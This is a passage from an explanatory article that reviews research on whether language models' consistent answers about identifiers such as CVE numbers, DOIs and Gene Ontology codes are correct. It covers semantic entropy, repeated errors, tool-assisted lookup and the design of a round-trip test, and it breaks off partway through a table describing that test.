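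Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in one. The models may instead have learned it in only one direction. A multiple-choice question puts the answer in the prompt, so a model can work from each option in the direction it learned. If a model has learned only that CVE-2016-3722 is a flaw in Jenkins, it may fail to name the number from a description of the flaw. But given four numbers to choose from, it could recall what each one refers to and pick the one that matches.

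Thinking could help in the same way, by letting the model generate several answers and check each. It narrowed GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

Under either explanation, a model that reliably picks the right identifier has probably stored some link between that identifier and the record, so multiple choice is a useful follow-up when two open answers conflict. The wrong options need to be real identifiers that resemble the right one, such as CVE numbers from the same year. Otherwise the model could succeed by ruling out obviously wrong options.

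### The same fact in another task

An older and more general form of the round-trip test compares a model's answer with its judgement of that answer. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, call agreement between the two "generator–validator consistency". In their example, ChatGPT in September 2023 answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8 but "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15.

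In a simple version of the test, researchers ask the model whether its own answer is right. A model that always said yes would be perfectly consistent. Li and colleagues prevented this by varying which response would count as consistent. For factual questions, they told the model to write one correct and one misleading answer. In a separate prompt, they showed it both answers in random order and asked which was correct. A model that chose at random would be consistent half the time.

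GPT-4 was consistent on 95.3 percent of the factual questions, but its average across five kinds of task was only 75.8 percent. On a puzzle that required changing one number in an equation, it scored 62.0 percent, not far above chance. Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, scored 79.9 percent on the factual questions. A high score on those questions doesn't show that the answers were right, because a model could make up an answer and later rate it as more plausible than the deliberately misleading one it also wrote.

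In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) offer an explanation for why the kind of task matters. They tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 230 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries, at 105 saved stages of its training. At each stage, they tested every fact in six formats, including open questions, blanks to fill, multiple choice and true-or-false statements.

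If all the formats drew on one shared store, a fact the model could give in one format should also be available in any other format it had learned to handle. The model counted as able to handle a format once it was reliably right about at least a quarter of the facts in that format. In 47.9 percent of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the fact was not available by the expected stage. The share was 50.3 percent for a larger version with 32 billion parameters.

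Some of these delays may reflect the model's skill with a format rather than how it stores facts, because a model that is right about only a quarter of the facts in a format may not have mastered it. The team's second experiment avoids this problem by using fully trained models. For each combination of fact and format, the team searched for a small set of components that the model needed only for that combination. In one test of OLMo 2 7B on countries' official languages, switching off such a set reduced accuracy on the chosen combination by 29 to 89 percent. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8 percent.

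The search was designed to find separate components, so it shows that they exist but not that a model stores everything about a fact separately for each format. It also covered only well-known facts that the models could give in every format, so the results may not hold for rare identifiers.

Elhelo and colleagues also found that reasoning drew on more than one of these stores. When they switched off the components for the format they were testing, Gemma 2 9B lost 20 to 72 percent of its accuracy if it answered directly, but only 12 to 30 percent if it reasoned first. Switching off the components for another format hurt the model more when it reasoned than when it answered directly. This may explain the benefits of thinking that Calderon and colleagues observed.

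Some formats were more demanding than others. Facts that OLMo first learned in a format that required it to produce the answer were available in other formats 40 to 90 percent of the time, compared with 3 to 42 percent for facts it first learned to pick or judge. (Both ranges exclude true-or-false statements as the second format.) Picking the right CVE number from a list is therefore weak evidence that a model can write that number unaided.

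In a round trip, the model writes a long description in the forward step and a short code in the backward step. It could have learned to use the association for one task but not the other. To check this, a tester can give the model an authentic record and ask for the identifier in several formats. The direction stays the same, so the reversal curse can't explain a difference between formats.

### When several answers fit

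Two answers can also differ because the model interprets the question in two ways. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, studied 49 names that refer both to a company and to something else, such as Apple, Jaguar and Boeing. They confirmed that all six models could describe both meanings. They then asked for a property that only one meaning has, such as a company's founding year or a person's date of birth, and checked which meaning the model had used in its answer.

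The models chose the right meaning in 85.3 percent of cases on average. Without a hint, they were right 85.4 percent of the time when the intended meaning was their default and 74.5 percent of the time when it was the other one. The default meaning tended to be the more popular one on Wikipedia. When asked simply for Boeing's date of birth, no model gave William Boeing's. Mixtral, an open model, replied that Boeing was a company even when the prompt called Boeing a person.

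Models that chose the right meaning could still contradict themselves. Sedova and colleagues asked each model to confirm its own answers in yes-or-no questions, and every model rejected some of them. GPT-3.5 answered no when asked whether Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, then gave that same date as his birth date later in the reply. It could clearly produce the date, so the inconsistency came from the checking task rather than a missing fact. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

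When a question about an identifier is ambiguous, the description has usually left out a detail. Suppose a WordPress plugin has three flaws in the same version, each with its own CVE number, and the official descriptions differ only in the name of the vulnerable field. If a paraphrase drops that name, all three numbers fit. A model that had learned all three and picked one at random each time would, if asked twice, give different numbers two-thirds of the time, even though both answers would be correct for the description given.

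A round trip is especially prone to this problem because the model writes the description itself. It might recall the right flaw in the forward step but omit the field's name. In the backward step, it could then name one of the other two flaws without making another mistake.

A tester can detect this by looking up every identifier the model gives. If the description fits all of them, the question was ambiguous, but if it fits none, the model may have been guessing. A question can also be ambiguous because it doesn't name the vocabulary. "Ataxia" has codes in both HPO and ICD-10, so a prompt that asks only for "the code" has at least two right answers.

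### Can internal evidence settle the question?

Because retrieval and confabulation can produce the same text, some researchers have looked for differences in a model's internal activations. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained probes to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from the model's parameters. They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on passages from Wikipedia. Some passages contained an answer that the model had failed to recall in earlier tests. In others, the researchers removed an answer that the model could recall.

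The best probe reached an F₁ score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers given only the text of the passages scored between 0.65 and 0.68, so the probe detected much more than differences in wording. On an open model, such a probe could help show whether a correct CVE number in the backward step came from training or from the prompt.

The probe would not distinguish retrieval from confabulation, because an invented answer also comes from the parameters. In one test, Brink and colleagues asked 2,000 general-knowledge questions without any supporting text and counted every answer as coming from the parameters. The probe classified 95.5 to 99.6 percent of the answers the same way, depending on the model. Models of this size almost certainly got some of those questions wrong, so the probe must have given many wrong answers the same label as right ones. The researchers acknowledge that identifying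 the source correctly does not guarantee that an answer is right.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, came closer to the question by measuring how much a model's activations change when the wording does. They tested 16 open models on 4,411 facts and mathematics problems. For each item, they recorded the activations just before the answer began, then varied the wording, format, context and language of the question. They subtracted the shifts that a given change caused across all items, since these reveal nothing about a particular fact. The stability score of an item is

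stability = 1 / (1 + d)

where d is the remaining shift divided by the typical distance between two different items of the same type. A score of 0.5 means that changing the question moved the activations about as far as switching to another fact would.

The team took items that a model had answered correctly in the original wording and tested them with a type of change they had not used to calculate the score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 83.8 percent of the time on items with more stable activations and 66.3 percent of the time on items with less stable ones.

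However, the score may add little to what a tester can learn by comparing the answers themselves. Shi and colleagues measured activations in the last quarter of the model's layers immediately before it answered, when the activations already largely determine the answer. When the researchers copied these activations from the original question into a changed version of it, the model recovered the right answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent when the activations came from a different item. Stable activations may therefore indicate that an answer is stable without giving any separate information about where it came from. Adding the shift to a classifier that predicted whether an answer would change raised its AUC by only 1.2 percentage points.

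A more direct test would compare identifiers a model had certainly seen in training with invented ones. If the activations differed even when the model repeated its answers for both kinds, they would provide evidence that consistency alone cannot. Shi and colleagues' main comparison included only items the model had first answered correctly, so it does not show how stable the activations are when a model keeps giving the same wrong identifier.

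## How often is a consistent answer wrong?

In *Measuring LLM Self-consistency*, Jacomy and Borra (2024) asked several language models for the birth dates of 128 people, wording each question in 32 slightly different ways. When GPT-4 gave the same date all 32 times, it was right 90.8 percent of the time. Falcon-7B, a small open model, was equally consistent about 20 people but right about only one of them. How far to trust a consistent answer depends on how often the model repeats the same error and how many of the answers it has learned.

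### Turning disagreement into a warning

Researchers first used repeated sampling to catch answers that vary. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. For each passage, they sampled 20 more at temperature 1 and used ChatGPT to judge whether each of the 20 supported each sentence of the original. A sentence scored 0 if all 20 supported it and 1 if none did.

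Human annotators found errors in 73 percent of the 1,908 sentences, so 73 percent of randomly flagged sentences would contain errors. When sentences were flagged by their SelfCheckGPT scores, 93.4 percent of the flags were correct, averaged over the possible cut-offs (the area under the precision–recall curve). The best result using GPT-3's own token probabilities was 87.5 percent. A passage's average SelfCheckGPT score had a correlation of 0.78 with the annotators' ratings. The correlation rose to 0.86 when the team compared the passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the 20 samples.

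Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, proposed measuring disagreement between meanings, since a model can word one answer in many ways. Farquhar and colleagues developed this into the method of their 2024 *Nature* article. They sample several answers, group those that imply each other, and calculate the semantic entropy

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability that an answer has meaning c. If the tester can't see the model's probabilities, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(c).

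Suppose a tester asks ten times for the CVE number of the Jenkins flaw.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All the same | 0 |
| Eight the same, two others that differ from each other | 0.64 |
| Ten different numbers | 2.30 |

The entropy in the first row is 0 whether the repeated number is the correct CVE-2016-3722 or the non-existent CVE-2016-13580.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy predicted errors with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not help when a model is consistently wrong. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) conclude more broadly that methods for detecting hallucinations detect consistency rather than correctness.

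### Why a wrong answer can repeat

A model may repeat an error because it learned something false from its training text. It may also fall back on a default answer when it hasn't learned the right one, as GPT-4 did when it gave the same ontology codes for many different terms.

Some default answers are sensible guesses. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answered baseball all three times it was asked what sport Masahito Noto plays. He plays football, but baseball is a likely guess for an athlete with a Japanese name, which may be why the model repeated it.

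Other defaults have nothing to do with the subject. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, shuffled the options of 48 multiple-choice science questions and ran each version 50 times. The content of GPT-4.1-mini's most common answer stayed the same in every order for only 35 percent of the questions. The model chose option D, regardless of its content, about 16 percent of the time, when an even spread would have been 25 percent. If a tester never changes the order of a list of CVE numbers, a model could likewise pick the same number consistently because of its position.

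Models can also be confident in a wrong answer even when they have learned the right one. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) started with questions that open models of 7 to 27 billion parameters had answered correctly in repeated attempts. They put irrelevant text before each question, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and kept the cases that the model now got wrong. They then found the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the errors had a certainty above that threshold.

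About a fifth of the errors by the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B began with a token that the model had given a probability of at least 0.9. Sampling the same prompt again would usually repeat such an error. With Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions, the confident errors under two different introductions overlapped by 27 percent, compared with about 4 percent for random selections of errors, so they were more than noise. Removing the introduction would have restored the right answer, so changing the context can expose some errors that resampling misses.

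Reasoning before answering can make errors repeat more often. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, and calculated the probability that two wrong answers to a problem coincide:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is the number that give the wrong answer a. If six of eight answers are wrong, and four of them are identical while the other two differ from those four and from each other, C is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5) = 0.4.

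Reasoning raised the average of C in all ten comparisons. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, it rose from 0.14 to 0.26 for the 8-billion-parameter model. With reasoning, the models were also wrong less often, so majority voting remained about as useful as before. The test covered mathematics and multiple-choice problems. The effect may not extend to factual recall, where Faghih and colleagues saw the larger Qwen3 models become less consistent.

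### How many errors are stable?

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) count an error as "self-consistent" only if the model's deterministic answer is wrong and 15 further samples, drawn at temperature 0.5, all mean the same thing. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones as smaller models, or slightly more, so a larger share of their mistakes would pass a consistency test.

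Semantic entropy separated the varying errors from correct answers with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the model and the questions. For the stable errors, its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. This was almost inevitable, because Tan and colleagues chose those errors for their lack of variation.

The probe results are more informative, because a probe reads the model's activations instead of comparing answers. Probes trained and tested on the same kind of question had an AUC of 0.86 to 0.96 for varying errors but only 0.75 to 0.86 for stable ones. Stable errors apparently resemble correct answers more closely in the model's activations too.

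Darshan and colleagues used a looser definition. They drew three answers to each question and counted an error as repeated if at least two answers agreed and none was right. In three of their four models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, 59 to 77 percent of the wrongly answered questions had a repeated error. In the fourth, Dream 7B, the share was 16 to 30 percent.

Llama 3.1 8B failed 29.1 percent of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia set, and 66.5 percent of those failures were repeated errors, so it repeated a wrong answer on about 19 percent of all the questions. Even if all its correct answers were consistent, at least 21 percent of its consistent answers would be wrong. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, the same calculation gives at least 60 percent.

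Whether an error repeats depends heavily on the model. Dream and another model, LLaDA, failed 347 of the same questions. On 181 of these, LLaDA repeated an error while Dream's answers varied, and the reverse happened on only 17. A tester therefore can't assume that the rate of repeated errors in one model applies to another.

Stronger models have the same problem on hard questions. Ding analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, with 50 samples per question. The rank correlation between agreement among the samples and a correct majority answer ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80 percent of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77 percent of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48 percent of those cases. GPT-4.1-mini, instructed to reason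 step by step, had an error rate of 28 percent at that level of agreement.

Ding also ran a smaller test on newer models from Anthropic, with ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. When at least 80 percent of the samples for a question agreed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 20 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong 36 percent. Some of these errors may lie in the answer key, because a minority of questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled. Some of the agreement may also be due to chance, because each question has only four options.

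### Checking against a second model

If errors are specific to one model, a second model could expose them. Tan and colleagues found some support for this. Llama 3.1 70B made the same stable error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one.

They built a detector on this basis. A second model reads the first model's answer, and the detector combines the scores from probes on both models' activations. For stable errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, adding Llama 3.1 70B raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.879. The method requires access to both models' activations and a set of answers already marked right or wrong. Without these, a tester can still ask both models the question and compare their answers.

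Other studies have found much more overlap between models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with three wrong options. Two models choosing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time, but the paper reports substantially more agreement, reaching 97 percent for two closely related Llama models. Models from the same developer tended to agree more on their errors, and so did more accurate models.

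In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the other models often outvoted it.

These results are compatible with the 9.6 percent because Tan and colleagues counted all the questions on which the first model was stably wrong, including those that the second got right. The other two studies looked only at cases where the models being compared were wrong, and a short list of options makes models more likely to agree by chance. But models can also invent the same name without such a list. In *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of errors in Rust code, 55 percent of the invented modules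 came from more than one model, compared with 25 percent of other inventions. According to the study, this is probably because the models' training data had similar gaps.

A plausible module name is easier to guess than an arbitrary code. If two unrelated models give the same seven-digit number for a term, both have probably learned the pairing rather than guessed it. The pairing could still be false, since models from different companies may have trained on the same faulty web page. Comparing answers with a second model is therefore more useful for catching invented codes than widely copied mistakes. When the two models disagree about an obscure record, both may well be wrong.

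### Changing the context

In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) put a neutral sentence on the same topic before the unchanged question. For example, before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, they add that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career. They collect 30 answers with added sentences and 30 without. Their score, Cross-Contextual Consistency (C3), is 1 minus the distance between the two distributions of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

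They tested 16 models on six benchmarks, and ten more models on one of those benchmarks. The table shows the averages for the 16 models on SimpleQA. The calibration error is the average gap between a score, treated as the probability that an answer is right, and the share of answers that were right.

| Source of the score | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the question | 0.792 | 0.393 |
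| Paraphrasing the question | 0.773 | 0.411 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.490 | 0.778 |
| Adding neutral context (C3) | 0.823 | 0.166 |

C3 was only slightly better than repetition at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Its main advantage was that it overstated the models' reliability less. Paraphrasing did worse than repetition, and Wu and colleagues suggest this was because some paraphrases changed the question's meaning.

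C3 had the highest AUC on all six benchmarks, but only 0.597 on high-school statistics questions. That set contained a cluster of questions on which the models gave the same wrong answer whatever the context. Wu and colleagues call such questions "biased" and warn that a model can be consistent and still wrong.

The definition of C3 also creates a problem for identifiers. C3 compares the distributions of answers with and without the extra sentence, and the score is high when the distance between them is small. A model that scatters its guesses in the same way in both conditions therefore scores high, so a tester would also need to check that the answers agree within each condition.

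### Rare and famous records

Jacomy and Borra made much smaller changes to their prompts. They combined five edits, such as replacing one word with a synonym or dropping the initial capital, which gave 32 versions. They kept random sampling to a minimum. Their consistency score is the probability that two of the 32 answers, picked at random, are the same. GPT-4, which they queried in July 2023, had the highest average score, at 70.5 percent. It answered correctly 54.4 percent of the time.

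The 128 people came from Wikipedia's lists for France, Japan, Ethiopia and Portland, Oregon, and ranged from obscure to famous. Averaged over the models, consistency correlated at 0.72 with fame, measured by the logarithm of page views. But Falcon-7B was no more consistent about famous people than about others. FLAN-T5, which never gave a correct date, was perfectly consistent about four people.

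The 90.8 percent for GPT-4 therefore applies only to one model and one mix of people. With a list of obscure people, GPT-4 would have known fewer of the dates, and a larger share of its consistent answers would probably have been wrong.

A calculation with invented figures shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a model answers consistently for 90 percent of the records whose identifiers it knows and for 20 percent of those it doesn't. Assume that its consistent answers are right in the first group and wrong in the second. If it knows a share k of the records, the share of its consistent answers that are right is

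0.9k / [0.9k + 0.2(1 − k)]

For 1,000 records, this gives:

| Identifiers known | Consistent and right | Consistent and wrong | Share of consistent answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 700 | 630 | 60 | 91% |

In both rows, a consistent answer multiplies the odds that the model knows the identifier by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). The results differ because those odds start at 1 to 9 in the first row and 7 to 3 in the second. To make consistent answers 90 percent reliable in the first row, the tester would have to cut the rate of repeated wrong answers from 20 percent to about 1 percent. Asking questions whose answers are hard to guess helps lower that rate, which is also the idea behind indirect queries about authors.

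Real collections mix the two situations. In tests by Hier and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the correct Gene Ontology code for 17.8 percent of terms overall, with about 39 percent correct for terms in use and 0.4 percent for unused ones. If these rates stand for the share of codes the model has learned, and the invented figures of 90 and 20 percent apply, about 49 percent of its consistent answers would be right overall, compared with about 74 percent for terms in use and about 2 percent for unused terms. A tester who relied on the overall figure would trust consistent codes too little for terms in use and far too much for unused ones.

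## What changes when the model can look records up?

A model that can search the Gene Ontology will find the code for a rare term as easily as the code for a common one, because the database lists both. Rarity in the training text then matters much less, but repeating a question now tests the whole system and no longer shows what the model has learned. In that system, the model writes a query, a search engine or database returns results, and the model chooses a record and copies its identifier.

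Any of these steps can make two answers differ, or make them agree for reasons unrelated to memory. A model that learned nothing about the Jenkins flaw will still give the right CVE number every time if its search always brings up the right page. If the search always brings up a similar flaw, the model may give the same wrong number every time without having learned anything false. So a tester who wants to measure memory has to switch the tools off.

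### One prompt, ten reports

A deep research agent is a system that runs many web searches and writes a long report with citations. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's agent the same open-ended question about cybersecurity ten times in April 2026. They extracted the web addresses each report cited and the entities it named, such as companies, hacking groups and software products. They then compared all 45 pairs of reports using the Jaccard measure,

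J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of items two sets share, divided by the number of different items in both together. If one report cites pages 1, 2 and 3 and another cites pages 2, 3, 4 and 5, they share two of five pages, so J is 0.4. Identical sets score 1 and sets with nothing in common score 0. When each answer is a single identifier, J can only be 1 or 0, and its average is simply the match rate.

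The median overlap was about 0.12 for entities and just over 0.01 for citations. A typical report named 162 different entities and cited 79 web addresses, so two reports of that size would share about 35 entities but only one or two addresses. The agent was fairly likely to mention a well-known hacking group again, but it almost never cited the same page for it.

Overlap was highest for hacking groups and geopolitical actors, and close to zero for security products and software targets. Pykälä and Kaski suggest this reflects the number of candidates, since there are few prominent hacking groups and many products. If so, some of the higher overlap may be chance agreement, and it doesn't show that the agent was more reliable about hacking groups.

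The low overlap between citations doesn't show that the agent invented its sources either. One report could cite the National Vulnerability Database for the Jenkins flaw, and another GitHub's advisory. Their citations would have a Jaccard score of 0, though both pages are real and support the same claim. Both reports should still give the same CVE number, because the flaw has only one.

To check whether a cited page was invented, *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) and *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) both request its address. If the page is gone, they search for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. If there is no copy to show that the page once existed, they count the address as invented. Both describe the resulting count as a lower bound, but it could be too high, because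 the archive doesn't save every page and a real page that it missed would be counted as invented.

Pykälä and Kaski studied one system and one prompt, and they could not use Google's interface to separate changes in the search results from changes in how the agent used them. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the two in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*. They built an agent on an open Qwen3 model and used a search service designed to return the same results for the same query. They ran the agent ten times on each of 20 questions, adding randomness only to selected parts of the process, such as writing queries, summarising pages or drawing conclusions.

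In this setting, citations varied less than findings, averaging 0.44 compared with 0.76 on a scale from 0 (all runs agree) to 1 (the runs share nothing). The contrast with Google's agent probably has several causes. Zhai and colleagues held the search results steady and asked questions with definite answers, and their reports cited only six or seven pages on average.

Randomness at the first step affected the final report more than randomness later, because a different first query or conclusion changes the steps that follow. More stable answers were not reliably more accurate. In the condition with the most stable answers, two runs disagreed 28 percent of the time and 34 percent of answers were right. In the most accurate condition, two runs disagreed 59 percent of the time and 56 percent of answers were right. The accuracy figures are rough because there were only 20 questions, but they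 don't support using stability as a substitute for checking the answers.

### Bibliographic entries with search switched on

Models without search often invent references. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested what remains of this problem when models can search the web. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 real papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. For each paper, the models had to return an entry in BibTeX, a standard format for references. The researchers checked nine fields in each of the 2,793 entries, accepting details from either the preprint or the published version.

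| Papers | Fields correct | DOIs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Popular, 2010–2022 | 92.7% | 90.0% |
| Rarely cited, 2015–2025 | 82.0% | 73.0% |
| Recent, 2025–2026 | 65.0% | 52.2% |
| All | 83.6% | 75.5% |

Only 50.9 percent of the entries were correct in every field, under a strict standard where small differences in the wording or formatting of a title counted as errors. The models left out the DOI in 16.0 percent of cases. When they gave one, it was right about 90 percent of the time.

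Rao and Callison-Burch interpret the decline in accuracy from popular to recent papers as evidence that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. The models searched for 97.4 percent of the entries, so a failure to search explains little of the decline. But popular papers are also easier to find on the web, and the researchers attribute a drop in accuracy between 2025 and 2026 papers to search engines not having indexed the newest ones. They note that the companies' interfaces don't reveal whether a model copied a field from a page or wrote it from memory, so the results can't show how much of the decline comes from reliance on memory and how much from recent papers being harder to find.

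In one of the two main types of error, the model replaced the whole entry with another paper's. For example, when asked for "Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy", published in the *Journal of Clinical Oncology*, GPT-5 returned a paper from the *International Journal of Urology*. That paper was from the same year, had the same first author and was about recurrence after the same operation. The DOI, volume and pages GPT-5 gave all belonged to the wrong paper.

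In the other form, the model identified the right paper but got one field wrong. Gemini gave the correct title, authors, year and venue of a well-known 2012 paper on social networks, but listed its pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556.

Of the 1,372 entries with errors, 895 had one or two faulty fields. Only 14 met the researchers' definition of a substituted entry, which required at least three fields to come clearly from another paper. The other 463 had three or more faulty fields but did not meet that definition, though some may have been substitutions.

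Rao and Callison-Burch asked each model for each entry only once, so they did not measure consistency. A consistency test would probably be better at catching single wrong fields. A made-up page range or DOI is likely to change when the tester asks again, and comparing the entries field by field would reveal the change. The test would miss a field that the model leaves out every time, and omissions were the most common error in the study.

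A substituted entry is harder to catch this way, because the same search may lead to the same wrong paper each time. A round trip could also fail to expose it. GPT-5's entry was a coherent description of a real paper, so a model asked for that paper's DOI should return the one already in the entry. The two DOIs would match, but both would be wrong for the original request. A tester would catch the error immediately by comparing the title in the entry with the one in the request.

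### Choosing a record and copying it

Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, separated the choice of a record from the copying of its details. He took 104 papers from DBLP, a computer science bibliography, and turned them into vague references such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to find each paper and produce its entry. It did so in three ways, with three runs of each:

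- It searched the web and wrote the entry.
- It searched DBLP and wrote the entry from what it found.
- It searched DBLP and passed the chosen record's key to a program, which copied the entry straight into a file.

The proportions of perfect entries were 28.2, 47.1 and 82.7 percent. Szeider's breakdown of the errors lets us calculate how often each method found the right paper, and how often the entry was perfect when it did.

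| Method | Right paper | Perfect entry, given the right paper | Wrong paper | Nothing found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 51.3% | 55% | 18.6% | 30.1% |
| DBLP, model writes | 83.6% | 56% | 15.1% | 1.3% |
| DBLP, program copies | 82.7% | 100% | 15.7% | 1.6% |

Searching the DBLP database instead of the web made the model much better at finding papers, but barely changed how often it wrote a perfect entry for a paper it had found. With web search, the model sometimes invented page numbers or replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". With DBLP, it corrupted nothing but often left out the DOI, volume or pages.

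Letting a program copy the entry removed these errors. The 100 percent result is partly due to the test's design, since the correct answers also came from DBLP. The share of wrong papers still stayed between 15 and 19 percent with every method. Szeider attributes the wrong papers to the vague references, some of which fitted several papers.

Rao and Callison-Burch also gave their models a program that fetches entries from bibliographic databases. When GPT-5 and Claude had to find each paper's DOI or web address themselves and then call the program, the share of correct fields rose from 80.9 to 85.3 percent. In another version, software fetched the database entry first and the model only revised its earlier answer. GPT-5 then reached 92.5 percent, compared with 86.7 percent when it called the program itself. The researchers attribute the gain to separating searching from revising. But the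 software started from the benchmark's own address or DOI for each paper, which an ordinary user wouldn't have, so some of the improvement may come from being given the right record.

The idea of leaving identifiers to software predates these studies. Caufield, Hegde and colleagues (2024), in *Structured Prompt Interrogation and Recursive Extraction of Semantics (SPIRES)*, used a model to pick out the terms in a text and ordinary software to match them against an ontology. In a test on 100 randomly chosen Gene Ontology terms, this method produced 98 correct identifiers with GPT-3.5-turbo. When the researchers asked the same model for the identifiers directly, 3 of its 100 answers were correct. GPT-4-turbo refused to answer the direct question, citing a lack of access to databases.

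The comparison shows how little these older models could recall, but it makes matching look easier than it often is. The researchers supplied the official names of the terms, so the model mainly had to pass each name on unchanged. Even so, on 100 terms from MONDO, an ontology of diseases, SPIRES found 97 correct identifiers with GPT-3.5-turbo but only 18 with GPT-4-turbo. In some cases GPT-4-turbo had apparently altered the name, for example by shortening "UV-induced skin damage, susceptibility to" to "skin damage", so the software looked up the wrong name.

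Web search does not fully replace matching against the ontology. In a 2025 talk, *Grounding Large Language Models in Reality for Biomedical Information Extraction*, Caufield, the lead developer of SPIRES, estimated that more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's answers to a list of Gene Ontology terms would be wrong in some way. He said web search helped but did not eliminate the errors.

### What a lookup can settle

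A lookup can also check an identifier after the model has produced it. AI4Curation's *How to Make Identifiers Hallucination-Resistant*, a guide for people who maintain scientific databases, recommends asking the model for both the identifier and the official name. Software then checks that the identifier exists and that the name matches the one in the database. For example, GO:0005515 passes with the name "protein binding" but fails with "DNA binding", and GO:9999999 fails because it doesn't exist.

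Looking up the record is more reliable than asking the model to confirm its own answer. In a round trip, the tester can look up the original number instead of running the backward step, then compare the official record with the one the model wrote. The result then doesn't depend on whether the model can recall the association in reverse.

Looking up an identifier shows whether it exists and what it names, but not whether it names what the user meant. A model asked for the code of "kidney development" could answer "GO:0005515, protein binding" and pass the check, because that code and name do belong together. Software can catch this mistake if the request contains the official name, but not if someone has to work out which record fits a description.

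In *FlyAOC*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for that harder task. An agent receives the name and a short description of a fruit-fly gene, a collection of 16,898 papers and tools for searching the ontologies. It must choose the Gene Ontology terms that describe what the gene does, and the researchers compare its choices with those of expert curators. Looking up the proposed codes would not be enough, because they could all be valid and still describe the gene poorly. The scoring gives partial credit for terms related to the ones the curators chose.

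DOIs can also be ambiguous, because a preprint and the journal article based on it can each have one. Both are real and lead to the same work, so looking them up doesn't show which version the user wanted. In a sample of 76 DOIs that Rao and Callison-Burch's software had not matched automatically, a human reviewer disagreed with the model acting as judge on 29, mostly or entirely because of such pairs.

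Repeating the question can still be useful when the model can look records up. If it returns two different identifiers and both exist, either it chose the wrong record at least once or the request fits more than one record.

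## How should a test be designed and scored?

To measure memory, a tester turns off web search and every other tool, then arranges the questions so that each failure has as few explanations as possible. The round-trip test that Abdullah and colleagues ran on ChatGPT is a good starting point because it already had most of the parts and mainly needs better controls. It used real and non-existent CVE numbers, a forward step, and a backward step on both genuine and model-written advisories. The design below uses CVE numbers but works in much the same way for DOIs and ontology codes.

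| Question | Material | What the answers measure |
|---|---|---|
| Write the record for this identifier | Real identifiers | How often the forward step succeeds |
| Write the record for this identifier | Unassigned identifiers | How often the model invents a record when it could abstain |
| Name the identifier of this record | True records | How often the backward step succeeds on a correct record |
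| Name the identifier of this record | Records the model wrote for real identifiers | How often the full round trip succeeds |
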